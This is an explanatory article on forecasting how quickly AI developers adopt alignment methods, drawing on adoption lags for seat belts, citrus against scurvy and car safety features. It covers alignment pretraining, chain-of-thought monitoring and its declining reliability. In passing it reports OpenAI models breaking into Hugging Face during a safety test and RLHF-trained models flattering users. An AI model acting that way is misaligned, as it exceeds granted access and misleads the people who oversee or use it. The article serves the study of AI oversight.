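# Adoption lags of safety technologies as a guide to how fast AI developers will take up alignment methods

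## Adoption lag, alignment methods and the forecasting task

Adoption lag is the time between two stated events in the spread of a new technology or practice, such as proof that a safety measure works and its use by most of the people or organisations that could use it. For artificial intelligence (AI), the practical question is how soon frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, will start using a newly published method that makes models safer. They may do so within months, after years, or never, and nobody can predict which from the method alone. But carmakers, airlines and hospitals have faced the same choice with other safety measures, and there are records of when they adopted them. Some measures that worked took decades to come into general use, and a few spread quickly.

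*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, February 2026) describes one method whose adoption could be forecast. Language models first learn by processing enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and that text includes a great deal of writing about AI systems behaving badly. The team generated documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well, and mixed them in until they made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave their models thousands of scenario questions, each with one aligned option and one misaligned option. Models trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for models trained with them. On questions for which the team had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points. A forecast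 for this method would give the probability that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind trains its main models this way by the end of 2027 or 2030.

### Adoption and diffusion

Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology or practice, followed by actual use. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population of possible users over time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make much the same distinction in their essay on AI as a "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and they warn that the number of users can overstate how much a technology is used. In August 2024 about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

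Company announcements need similar care. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. AI developers borrowed the idea from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several leading developers now refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks, but adoption across the industry is inconsistent. The report also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes.

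*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), the standard work on diffusion, describes how slowly sailors were given citrus to prevent scurvy, which killed more of them on early long voyages than war or accidents did. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice every day to the men on one of his four ships, and they stayed healthy. On the other three ships, 110 of 278 men had died by the halfway point. James Lind, a naval physician, ran another trial in 1747 and cured his citrus patients within days. The British Navy adopted citrus for its crews in 1795, and the Board of Trade did the same for merchant ships in 1865. The lag from Lancaster's voyage was 194 years in the navy and 264 in the merchant fleet, on much the same evidence. The navy readily accepted new ships and guns during its delay, so general conservatism is a poor explanation.

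For most innovations, the total number of adopters follows an S-curve over time. A few people adopt at the start. The curve then climbs steeply, usually after 10 to 20% of the population has adopted, because many of the rest now know a user whose opinion they trust. Later it flattens because few non-users remain. The level at which it flattens, called the ceiling, is often below 100%. The slope varies a great deal. Mobile phones and video recorders took only a few years to become widespread in the United States, while Rogers puts seat belts among the ideas that need decades.

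Such a curve is hard to apply to frontier developers because there are so few of them. If five companies count as the frontier, each adoption raises the total by 20 percentage points, and a single holdout caps it at 80%.

### Two alignment methods and the time available

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, or for checking that it does. The most familiar is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare several answers from a model and mark the better ones. Engineers use those judgements to train a second model to predict how people would rate an answer, then adjust the first model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the principal way of fine-tuning AI models. It also describes the method's main weakness, that a high rating is only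 a rough stand-in for good behaviour. Models trained this way sometimes flatter the user.

The other example, chain-of-thought monitoring, checks a model instead of shaping it. Current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have them do this mainly because it improves the answers. Since the text already exists, a developer can run a second model over it to flag signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 2026). The written steps need not match the computation that produced the answer, so finding no sign of trouble in them is weaker evidence than finding one.

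In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would likely have caught the activity if it had been running. A survey asking which companies "use chain-of-thought monitoring" would have counted OpenAI as an adopter, even though it was not using the method where it was needed.

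This method may also work only for a limited time, because it depends on models putting their important reasoning into readable text, and there are signs that they are doing less of this. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" for GPT-6 Astra, but still released the model in September 2026. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible.

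So the lag determines whether a method does any good. Suppose a monitoring technique published today will work on new models for three more years. A developer that adopts it after one year gets two years of protection, while one that adopts it after four years gets none. The lag matters in the same way when the deadline is the arrival of a dangerous capability, since a method adopted after that protects no one. A forecaster therefore needs the probability that the lag is shorter than the time available, which is more useful than the average lag.

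Time can also be short before a single release. Some outside testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get days instead of weeks to examine a model. A safety check that takes three weeks will not fit into that schedule, even if the company thinks highly of it.

### The alignment tax

Developers have reasons not to use a working alignment method, and most of them involve the alignment tax, or safety tax. This is the extra expense, delay or lost capability that a developer accepts by using the method. The LessWrong entry *alignment tax* points out that the word "tax" can mislead, because developers may give up staff time, computing or performance as well as money. Real methods fall between a tax of zero, which would leave nobody a reason to deploy the unaligned version, and a tax so high that the aligned system loses all of its performance,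 in which case nobody would align it.

Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, writing from experience at OpenAI, separates the tax into three parts.

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Leike converts it into computing cost: if the aligned model needs T% more computing per answer to get back to the old level, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one pays 100%.
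- A development tax is the effort of aligning the model, including researchers, computing and pay for human raters. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings, was 5 to 20% of what it had cost to develop GPT-3, the model underneath.
- A time-to-deployment tax is delay. The whole sequence of collecting ratings, training and testing took about nine months for GPT-3. Once OpenAI could reuse its code and data, it could produce a fairly good model within three.

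Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch suppliers easily. The evidence for this is thin. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were used more widely, but Leike concedes that the products also differed in other ways.

Training on human ratings made models better for most uses, and customers preferred the trained models. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A method that improves the product will spread for commercial reasons, so how fast it spreads is a poor guide to how fast a method will spread when its only benefit is safety.

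In 2021, staff at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a simple model in which a company will align its systems if the pressure on it to use reliable alignment techniques is greater than the inconvenience of using them. Under this model, people can try to shorten a lag either by getting companies to accept the inconvenience, through persuasion or coordination between companies, or by reducing the inconvenience. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry credits this distinction to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

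Coordination matters because the burden of the tax on a developer depends partly on whether its competitors bear it too. Davies and Bearman observe that most frontier developers seem to regard readable reasoning as important, yet each may hesitate to preserve it without assurance that its competitors will do the same. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers an extreme case in which every company agrees to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. This would be safe, but the gains from breaking such an agreement are so large that many companies would build more capable systems anyway.

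### Rogers's five attributes

Cost is only part of what makes an innovation spread. Rogers names five attributes that help explain why some innovations spread faster than others. He stresses that their effect depends on how potential adopters perceive them, so an objective advantage does not speed adoption if nobody notices it.

| Attribute | Meaning | Example from Rogers |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better the innovation seems than what it replaces | Large Californian farms quickly bought mechanical tomato pickers, which were too expensive for small growers |
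| Compatibility | How well it fits the adopters' values, experience and needs | In a Peruvian village where custom reserved boiled water for the sick, a two-year campaign persuaded 11 of 200 families to boil theirs |
| Complexity | How hard it is to understand and use | One villager could not see how germs survived in water that would drown a person |
| Trialability | Whether people can test it on a small scale first | Iowa farmers planted hybrid seed corn on part of their land before switching over |
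| Observability | Whether others can see the results | Solar water heaters in California appeared in clusters, three or four to a block |

Complexity slows adoption, and the other four speed it up. Rogers considers relative advantage and compatibility the most important.

*Alignment Pretraining* does well on several of these. It is compatible with what developers already do, because it adds documents to a training mix they already assemble and needs no new algorithm. It is also fairly easy to try, because a company could test it on a model it already has. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 1% of a base model's training. After further training, those models chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout.

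Relative advantage is harder to judge. The experiments used models orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones and measured behaviour with a multiple-choice test, so a frontier developer would be right to ask whether the gain carries over. The benefit is also hard to observe because it consists of failures that do not happen, a common problem with preventive measures.

Observability is the weakest point, because rivals and regulators cannot see what goes into a company's training data. The same problem affects a different family of methods, those that use AI to help people judge difficult answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the extent to which developers use these methods to train the most advanced models is not publicly known. Poor observability slows diffusion and leaves forecasters without adoption dates.

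### The steps of the forecast

A forecast from the historical record goes through six steps. Each one needs the result of the step before it.

1. Define the lag. The forecaster picks the event that starts the clock and the event that stops it. With scurvy, starting from Lind's trial instead of Lancaster's voyage cuts the navy's lag from 194 years to 48.
2. Fit a curve. Records of use are usually partial, with a few percentages for scattered years. An S-curve fitted to them gives an estimate of when use passed the halfway mark and where it will level off.
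3. Gather cases. The past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to learn from form the reference class. Useful candidates have good dates and differ in speed: seat belts and other car safety features, collision-avoidance equipment in airliners, crew resource management (training that teaches flight crews to share information and challenge mistakes), hand hygiene in hospitals, medical checklists, and programming languages that rule out common memory errors.
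4. Find predictors. Comparing fast cases with slow ones shows which features went with speed. Rogers's attributes are one set of candidates. Cost is another, and so is a mandate, meaning a law or regulation that requires the measure by a set date.
5. Test the resemblance. Frontier developers are few, rich and used to changing their software constantly, which ought to shorten their lags. They are also racing one another, which may lengthen them. A predictor that worked for hospitals deserves weight only if the reason it worked also applies to an AI company.
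6. Compute. The forecaster starts from the spread of lags in the reference class, adjusts it for the method's own features and for the differences between AI developers and earlier adopters, and reads off the probability of adoption by each date of interest. Setting those dates against the time available gives the chance that the method arrives soon enough to matter.

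## Choosing when the clock starts and stops, with seat belts as the example

The history of seat belts in the United States gives an adoption lag of 7, 17 or 57 years, depending on which two events a forecaster picks. All three figures are right, but they answer different questions. A forecaster can start or stop the clock at any of seven marks:

- Invention: someone produces a working design.
- Convincing proof: the evidence is good enough to persuade an informed sceptic.
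- First commercial use: a company sells a product that includes the measure.
- Availability to all: every new product comes with it.
- Use by half of the possible users.
- Use by nearly all of them, for which the forecaster has to choose a line, such as 90%.
- Correct routine use: people use the measure properly whenever they should. This is the hardest mark to date, and hospitals have the same trouble with hand washing.

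### Installation by carmakers

A seat belt could save someone only after a carmaker had installed it and a driver or passenger had fastened it. Kahane dates both steps in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety.

Ford and Chrysler offered lap belts as an option on some of their 1956 models. Wisconsin required them in the front seats of new cars from 1961, and about half the states had similar laws by 1964. American carmakers made front lap belts standard by 1964 or 1965. A federal rule required belts from January 1, 1968, but for front lap belts it mostly matched what the industry was already doing.

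Volvo introduced the three-point belt, which joins a lap strap and a chest strap at one buckle, in Sweden in 1959 and in the United States in 1963. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a profile of the Volvo engineer who designed it, the company let every other carmaker use the design free of charge. Yet fewer than 1% of new US cars had three-point belts in 1967. The share rose to 28% in 1969 and was still only 26% in 1973. The 1968 rule allowed separate lap and shoulder belts, which American carmakers used instead. NHTSA then required the joined belt from September 1973, and the share reached 100% in 1974 models. A curve fitted to the figures for 1969 to 1973 would have put the ceiling on adoption at about 27%.

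When the shoulder strap was separate, only 15 to 25% of the people who fastened a lap belt also fastened the strap. Buckling the joined belt fastened both.

Older cars stay on the road for years after a safety technology is in every new car. Cars with the older front lap belts still made up 67% of those on the road in 1975 and 12% in 1985.

### Dating the proof

Early studies compared injury rates among belted and unbelted people in crashes, and estimated that lap belts cut deaths or serious injuries by between 35% and 78%. Researchers knew these figures were probably too high, because people who buckle up also tend to drive more carefully and have milder crashes, and some uninjured people may have falsely said they were wearing a belt.

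Bohlin's *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (1967) covered 37,511 front-seat occupants and found that the three-point belt cut injuries by between 0 and 90%, depending on the speed and the type of injury. 1967 is a reasonable date for convincing proof, although the evidence came from the company that sold the belt. In 1974 and 1975 NHTSA sent teams to investigate crashes involving 21,000 front-seat occupants. After adjusting for crash severity, it estimated that three-point belts cut moderate and severe injuries by 57%, and suggested that the reduction in deaths might be close to 60%. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate for deaths to between 40 and 50%, partly because countries that had made belts compulsory were saving fewer lives than a 60% effect implied.

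The cleanest evidence on how well seat belts work came in 1986, when the researcher Leonard Evans compared two people in the same car. Kahane describes NHTSA's later version, which used crashes that killed the driver, the front passenger or both. When neither wore a belt, there were 0.983 driver deaths per passenger death. When only the driver wore one, the ratio was 0.489. The belt therefore reduced the driver's risk by 1 − 0.489/0.983, or about 50%. Since both people were in the same crash, its severity cancels out. NHTSA combined four such comparisons into an overall estimate of 48%, close to the 45% it had been using.

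The proof that the seat belt works dates from 1967 by a loose standard and 1986 by a strict one. By the strict standard, carmakers had installed the belt in every new car 12 years before that proof existed. Companies often have to act on imperfect evidence, so a clock that starts at rigorous proof can give a negative lag.

### Use by drivers and passengers

In 1976, two years after every new car had three-point belts, 19% of drivers were wearing a belt. By 1979 the share had fallen to 11%, and in 1983 it was 14%. NHTSA got these figures by watching traffic in up to 19 cities.

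*Buckling Up* (2004), from the Transportation Research Board of the US National Academies, reviews how the early devices affected belt use. The board's companion history, *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*, covers advertising, laws and policing.

| Measure | Belt use without it, or before | Belt use with it, or after |
|---|---|---|
| Buzzer and light lasting at least a minute (1972 cars) | 23% | 25% |
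| Ignition interlock (1974 cars, against 1973 cars with buzzers) | 28% | 59% |
| Reminder lasting 4 to 8 seconds (rental cars, 1976 study) | 12.8% | 13.1% |
| State use laws (whole country, 1984 to 1987) | 14% | 42% |
| Highly visible policing (Elmira, New York) | 49% | 77% |
| Ford's longer reminder (2002 study) | 71% | 76% |

Advertising did little to raise seat belt use. NHTSA tried media campaigns of different strengths in three California communities and found no clear increase. An industry group spent nearly $1 million on advertising in southeast Michigan in the late 1970s and gained 4 or 5 percentage points.

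The first buzzers failed because drivers could easily defeat them. They left the belt buckled and tucked it behind the seat, or tied a knot in it so that it would not retract. NHTSA had commissioned a study in rental cars, where drivers with buzzers wore belts on about half of their trips, compared with 23% for drivers without them. People are less likely to tamper with a car they have rented for a few days. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied privately owned cars, it found that buzzers had no significant effect on belt use.

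Laws requiring people to wear belts worked much better, as other countries had shown well before 1984. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first in 1970, the other states followed, and use across Australia rose from just over 20% to about 75%. *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (Bohlin, 1977) puts use of Volvo's belt at about 25% in 1965/66 and over 90% in 1975.

American states began requiring seat belt use later. In 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered a phase-in of air bags or belts that fasten automatically, but offered to drop the requirement if states with belt-use laws covered two-thirds of the population by April 1989. Carmakers therefore set up a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, to get such laws passed. New York's came first, after a campaign by a medical coalition, and took effect on December 1, 1984. By 1987 national belt use had tripled,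 although in many states it fell slightly within a year of the law.

Marist Poll's *Time Machine* cites a survey for carmakers, reported in 1985, in which 86% of Americans believed that seat belts saved lives but only 41% said they wore them. Even 41% looks too high, since NHTSA's observers saw only 21% of drivers wearing them that year. Ignorance of the benefits was therefore not the main obstacle to seat belt use.

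Enforcement also raised belt use. Primary laws let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while secondary laws let them write a ticket only after stopping the driver for something else. In 2002, use was 80% in places with primary laws and 69% elsewhere, though other differences between the states may explain the gap. States that switched from secondary to primary laws are stronger evidence, and they quickly gained more than 10 points on average. Waves of visible policing also added 16 or 17 points in primary-law states but only 5 or 6 in the others.

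Use passed half in 1991, at 51%. It was 58% in 1994, when NHTSA began a new survey with a proper national sample, and 70.7% in 2000, as the magazine Safety+Health reported. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) gives 91.3% for 2025, and the annual figures first passed 90% in 2016. NHTSA itself had hoped for faster progress. It aimed for 70% by 1992 and 85% by 2000, and its national survey reached those levels in 2000 and 2010. (The agency set the second target using state surveys, which ran several points higher, so the second miss was smaller than it looks.)

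Even the 91.3% figure does not measure correct routine use, because observers work only in daylight and count someone as belted if a shoulder strap appears to cross the front of the body. Of the front-seat occupants who died in daytime crashes in 2024, 39.7% were not wearing a belt. Because the people who most need a belt are the least likely to wear one, average use overstates protection in fatal crashes.

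### The interlock and its aftermath

NHTSA required the ignition interlock on 1974 models as a stopgap until automatic protection was ready. The engine would start only if each front occupant had sat down and then pulled out or buckled the belt. No other device raised belt use in new cars nearly as much. A later survey of 19 cities found 67% belt use in cars with interlocks, higher than the figure in the table. But in October 1974, about a year after the requirement began, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any continuous buzzer that lasted more than 8 seconds.

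Only 12 to 15% of people wore belts at the time, so the device annoyed most buyers of new cars every time they drove. It also forced drivers to do something the law still left up to them, since no state required belt use. Many people found the belts clumsy and uncomfortable, the sensors were unreliable, and drivers had to buckle up even to idle the engine. Some owners disconnected the system, which reduced the early gains, and others complained to their representatives in Congress.

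NHTSA had some warning of this from the rental-car study it published before the requirement took effect. One-third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car, and belt use did not differ significantly between drivers with the interlock and drivers with buzzers.

The ban shaped seat belt reminders for decades. NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and chime lasting 4 to 8 seconds, which had no measurable effect, and the Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for that length. Carmakers could still install stronger reminders, but most chose not to for legal and marketing reasons. Ford eventually introduced the BeltMinder, which chimes and flashes on and off for up to five minutes. The 5-point gain in the table comes from two places in Oklahoma, so it is only suggestive. The board calculated that an equal gain nationwide would save at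 least 1,250 lives a year, and in 2004 it urged Congress to lift the 8-second limit.

In 2012 Congress told NHTSA to start work on a warning for rear seats. NHTSA (2025) finished the rule in January 2025, also strengthening the front-seat warning, and set the first deadline for September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026), the carmakers' trade association asked for more time, arguing that testing new software on a single model usually takes 24 to 36 months, while the rule left 15 months for all models. NHTSA agreed and moved the deadline to September 1, 2028, which is 54 years after the ban. The interlock cannot explain all of that delay, but the board found in 2004 that both NHTSA and the carmakers were still wary because of it.

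### The lags side by side

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and Chrysler offer lap belts (1956) | Front lap belts are standard in new American cars (1964–65) | 8 to 9 | How fast do makers move with some pressure from states? |
| Volvo sells the three-point belt (1959) | Every new US car has it (1974) | 15 | How long do all makers take to install a rival's free design? |
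| Bohlin's accident study (1967) | Every new US car has it (1974) | 7 | How long do makers and regulators take to act on published evidence? |
| Evans's comparison (1986) | Every new US car has it (1974) | −12 | Did makers wait for rigorous proof? |
| Every new US car has it (1974) | Half of drivers wear a belt (1991) | 17 | How long do people leave working equipment unused? |
| New York's use law (1984) | Half of drivers wear a belt (1991) | 7 | How fast does use follow once states begin to require it? |
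| Volvo sells the three-point belt (1959) | 90% of front-seat occupants wear a belt (2016) | 57 | How long does a working design take to protect nearly everyone? |

The 57 years divide into 15 for installation, 17 more until half of drivers wore belts, and another 25 until 90% did. Carmakers account for only about a quarter of the total, which mostly reflects the habits of millions of drivers. Someone forecasting what a company will do should therefore start from the 15-year or 7-year figure.

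### Marks for an AI company

A frontier developer is like the carmaker for some alignment methods and like the driver for others. A method that changes the training data, such as alignment pretraining, resembles an air bag because nobody has to switch it on once it is in the model. Air bags spread quickly once NHTSA required automatic protection, from 0.5% of new cars in 1986 to 99.5% in 1995. Chain-of-thought monitoring is more like a seat belt because someone has to keep running it. A monitor that stops an engineer's work until somebody reviews it may also provoke the same reaction as the interlock.

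Four marks are useful for a company of this kind:

1. Announced. The company says that it uses the method or will use it. This is the easiest mark to date and the weakest evidence of protection.
2. Used in one model. The documentation for a released model describes the method, much as Volvo's belt first appeared in cars for its home market.
3. Used in every model. This includes small, cheap models, models that only the company's own staff use, and old models that customers still rely on.
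4. Still used under deadline. The company applies the method even when a release is late or a rival has just launched something better.

The forecaster should stop the clock at the first mark where the method would prevent the harm. That is the third mark if any model could cause the harm, and the fourth if the harm is most likely when a company is in a hurry. OpenAI's monitoring, which was not running during the Hugging Face break-in, would have passed only the first mark and perhaps the second. The clock should start at the first public evidence that the method works, in past cases too. The forecaster should choose both marks before looking up any dates, because otherwise it is easy to pick the pair that gives the expected answer.

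Outsiders can rarely see the fourth mark, but they can forecast an earlier one and estimate the chance that the method goes on to reach the later ones. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of using a method in one model by the end of 2028, a 50% chance of extending it to every model by then if it does, and a 50% chance of keeping it under deadline pressure if it gets that far. The chance of reaching the fourth mark is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%, a quarter of the 60% chance of reaching the second.

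## Fitting a curve to partial adoption data

An S-curve fitted to a few scattered adoption figures usually dates the halfway point well if some of the figures come from before it and some from after. The final level of adoption is harder to estimate, because the person fitting the curve often has to assume it.

### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The most common S-curve is the logistic:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

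- F(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by year t.
- K is the ceiling.
- t₀ is the year in which the share reaches half of K.
- b is the slope, which sets how fast the share climbs.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The curve rests on the assumption that non-users copy users. Growth in any year is roughly b × F × (1 − F/K), so it is slow at both ends. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

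ln(F / (K − F)) = b(t − t₀)

Once the forecaster has chosen the ceiling K, two data points are enough to find b and t₀. Adoption then takes 4.39/b years to climb from 10% to 90% of K. But the curve will always fit two points exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right.

Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, proposed a variant in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). In the Bass model, someone who has not yet adopted does so in the next year with a probability of roughly p + qF. Here p is the pull of outside influences such as advertising, and q is the pull of people who have already adopted. If t is the number of years since launch, the share of eventual adopters who have adopted is:

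F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Multiplying by K gives the share of all possible users. When p is very small, the curve is almost a logistic with a slope of q.

A 1990 review by Sultan, Farley and Lehmann found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, at which half of the eventual adopters have adopted after six and a half years. The model is useful for small groups because it gives a probability for each company. With those values and five AI developers, one of which has adopted a method, each of the others has about an 11% chance (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.2) of adopting it in the next year. After three have adopted, the chance is 26%. The review mostly covered consumer products, so these percentages only illustrate the arithmetic.

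### What sets the slope

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of each state's corn land planted with hybrid seed. He found that profit explained much of the difference in slopes. Iowa farmers, who had a lot to gain, went from 10% to 90% in four years, and farmers in less profitable areas took longer. Griliches also let the ceiling vary, since hybrid seed was not profitable on all land. Some states started late because seed companies had not yet bred varieties for them, so a late start is weak evidence of how willing farmers were to adopt.

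Edwin Mansfield studied companies in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), which makes his results more relevant to AI developers. He took twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways, and dated their adoption by the large firms in each industry. The time until half of the firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. His estimate of the slope was:

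b = Z + 0.53π − 0.027S

Z is a constant for each industry. π measures profitability as the payback time firms normally required of an investment, divided by the innovation's payback time. S is the innovation's cost as a percentage of a firm's total assets. Innovations therefore spread faster when they paid back quickly and cost little relative to a firm's assets.

Mansfield's values of Z were all negative. An innovation that never pays for itself, such as a method whose only benefit is safety, has a π of zero, so the formula gives it a negative slope, which means it would not spread by imitation. His data included no innovation that unprofitable, and the formula may not hold for one.

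### Belt use as a worked example

NHTSA observed seat belt use of 14% in 1983 and 58% in 1994. A forecaster who assumes that everyone will eventually wear a belt would set K, the final adoption level, to 100%.

1. Convert both shares. For 1983, ln(0.14/0.86) = −1.815. For 1994, ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.323.
2. Find the slope. The difference is 2.138 over 11 years, so b = 0.194 a year.
3. Find the midpoint. t₀ = 1983 + 1.815/0.194, which is the first half of 1992.
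4. Find the duration. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/0.194, or about 23 years.
5. Project forward. The curve gives 82% for 2000 and 99.8% for 2025.

The curve's midpoint fits well, since observers recorded 51% use in 1991, but its projections are poor. Actual use was 70.7% in 2000 and 91.3% in 2025. The curve passes 90% in late 2003, but actual use did not do so until 2016, so the curve underestimates the lag to 90% by about 12 years.

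The two starting figures come from different surveys, but this mismatch cannot explain a miss of 11 points. The 1983 figure covers only drivers, while the 1994 figure, according to NHTSA's *National Occupant Protection Use Survey* (1997), also covers front passengers. If the 1983 figure was wrong by 3 points in either direction, the curve would still give between 80% and 84% for 2000.

The assumed ceiling and the state belt laws explain more. The laws pushed use from 14% to 42% between 1984 and 1987. On the scale where a logistic is a straight line, that jump made up 70% of the whole rise from 1983 to 1994. A fitted logistic spreads the jump over all 11 years and then projects the same pace into years that had no such jump. There was little room for another one, because 47 states had some type of belt law by 1994, according to Polson, Werth and Enriquez's slides on the survey.

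Changing each assumption separately shows how much it matters:

| Year | 1983 and 1994, ceiling 100% | 1983 and 1994, ceiling 92% | 1987 and 1994, ceiling 100% | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 82% | 79% | 71% | 71% |
| 2010 | 97% | 90% | 86% | 85% |
| 2016 | 99% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| 2025 | 99.8% | 92% | 96% | 91% |

Lowering the ceiling corrects the end of the curve but leaves the forecast for 2000 much too high. Starting the fit in 1987, after most of the jump, halves the slope to 0.092 and gives good forecasts for more than 20 years. This close match is partly luck, since the 1987 figure also comes from the old survey. By 2025 that curve is also too high, because use had almost stopped rising.

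A forecaster in the mid-1990s knew when the laws had come in and could have started the fit in 1987, but setting the ceiling at 92% required hindsight. The best guide at the time was experience abroad, where the figure was about 75% in Australia and over 90% for Volvo's belt in Sweden. A sensible forecaster would have run the calculation with several ceilings between 75% and 100% and reported the range.

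### How long a new feature takes to reach most cars

The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by American car insurers, forecasts how fast safety features will spread through the vehicles on the road. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported the institute's early estimates of how long features would take from introduction to reach 95% of registered vehicles. Side airbags and antilock brakes would each take 31 years, and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, would take 34.

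Later estimates of the lag are longer. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) estimates that stability control will reach 95% of registered vehicles in 2034, 39 years after it first went on sale. Automatic emergency braking is also expected to take 39 years, from 2006 to 2045.

The main reason is that the fleet turns over slowly. Americans buy about 15 million new vehicles a year and already have almost 300 million in use, according to Actuarial Review's *The Shifting Vehicle Fleet*. A year's new vehicles are therefore only about 5% of the total. The average passenger vehicle is now 12.8 years old, about 10% older than a decade ago, according to the National Safety Council. In 2023 automatic braking was standard on 78% of new vehicle lines but present on only 28% of registered vehicles.

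A mandate does little to speed adoption across all registered vehicles, because it applies only to new ones. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2015) compared forecasts with and without a hypothetical requirement for 2016 models. The requirement would have saved at most about six years. Front crash prevention, which covers warnings as well as automatic braking, would have reached 95% of vehicles in 2039 instead of 2045. Under actual mandates, stability control became compulsory in September 2011 and rear cameras in May 2018, and the institute expects them to reach 95% of vehicles 23 and 22 years later, respectively.

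Forecasts for AI developers should use the figures for new cars. Developers replace their main models within months, so a method in every new model soon reaches most users. Models that people download and run themselves are closer to old cars, since the developer cannot recall them.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To make a forecast, the institute's researchers combine registration counts with a list of which models have each feature. Where a feature is optional, they use records from about a dozen manufacturers to estimate how many buyers chose it. They project new sales and scrappage from 30-year trends and fit an S-curve close to the logistic, with a ceiling of 100%. They publish a new version almost every year, so old forecasts can be compared with later estimates.

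| Feature | Forecast made in | For the year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | 2017 | 2021 | 5% | 18% |
| Automatic braking | 2019 | 2023 | 24% | 28% |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2019 | 2023 | 10% | 7% |

The 2019 forecasts in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* were fairly accurate. Automatic braking reached 24% early, by less than a year. *Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles* (Highway Loss Data Institute, 2020) forecast 25 to 30% for 2024, with the lower figure for a recession. In June 2025 Matt Moore, a senior official at the institute, gave a figure of 32.4% in his slides *ADAS and Automated Driving*, without stating the year, which was probably 2024. The 2025 update forecasts 55% by 2029, according to the National Safety Council.

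The forecast in the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability and fitment of safety features on registered vehicles* (2017) was much worse, even though it allowed for a voluntary agreement by twenty carmakers to put automatic braking on nearly all of their new vehicles by September 2022. It probably missed because the carmakers moved well before the deadline. The share of new vehicle lines with the feature as standard rose from 7% in 2016 to 43% in 2019 and 67% in 2021. When only 1% of vehicles had the feature, the data contained almost no information about the slope. The estimate of 18% for 2021 comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2022).

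Yet the 2017 and 2024 forecasts both had 95% of vehicles equipped by 2045. That date depends mostly on when people scrap their old cars, so faster early adoption barely changed it.

In 2015 the institute expected curve-adaptive headlights, which turn with the steering, to be available on 95% of vehicles by 2045. Carmakers then made them standard on fewer new models for several years, and the institute moved the date to some time after 2050. It suggests that carmakers cut back because ordinary headlights had become good enough to earn top safety ratings. It also concedes that the feature may never reach 95%, an outcome that a curve with a ceiling of 100% cannot represent.

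These checks are not fully independent, because the same institute made both the forecasts and the later estimates. The forecasts also don't account for whether drivers leave a feature switched on. Moore's slides include dealership checks in which staff found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of vehicles in both 2018 and 2024. Systems that keep a car in its lane were switched on in 51% of vehicles in 2018 and 87% in 2024.

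### Unfinished cases and missing ones

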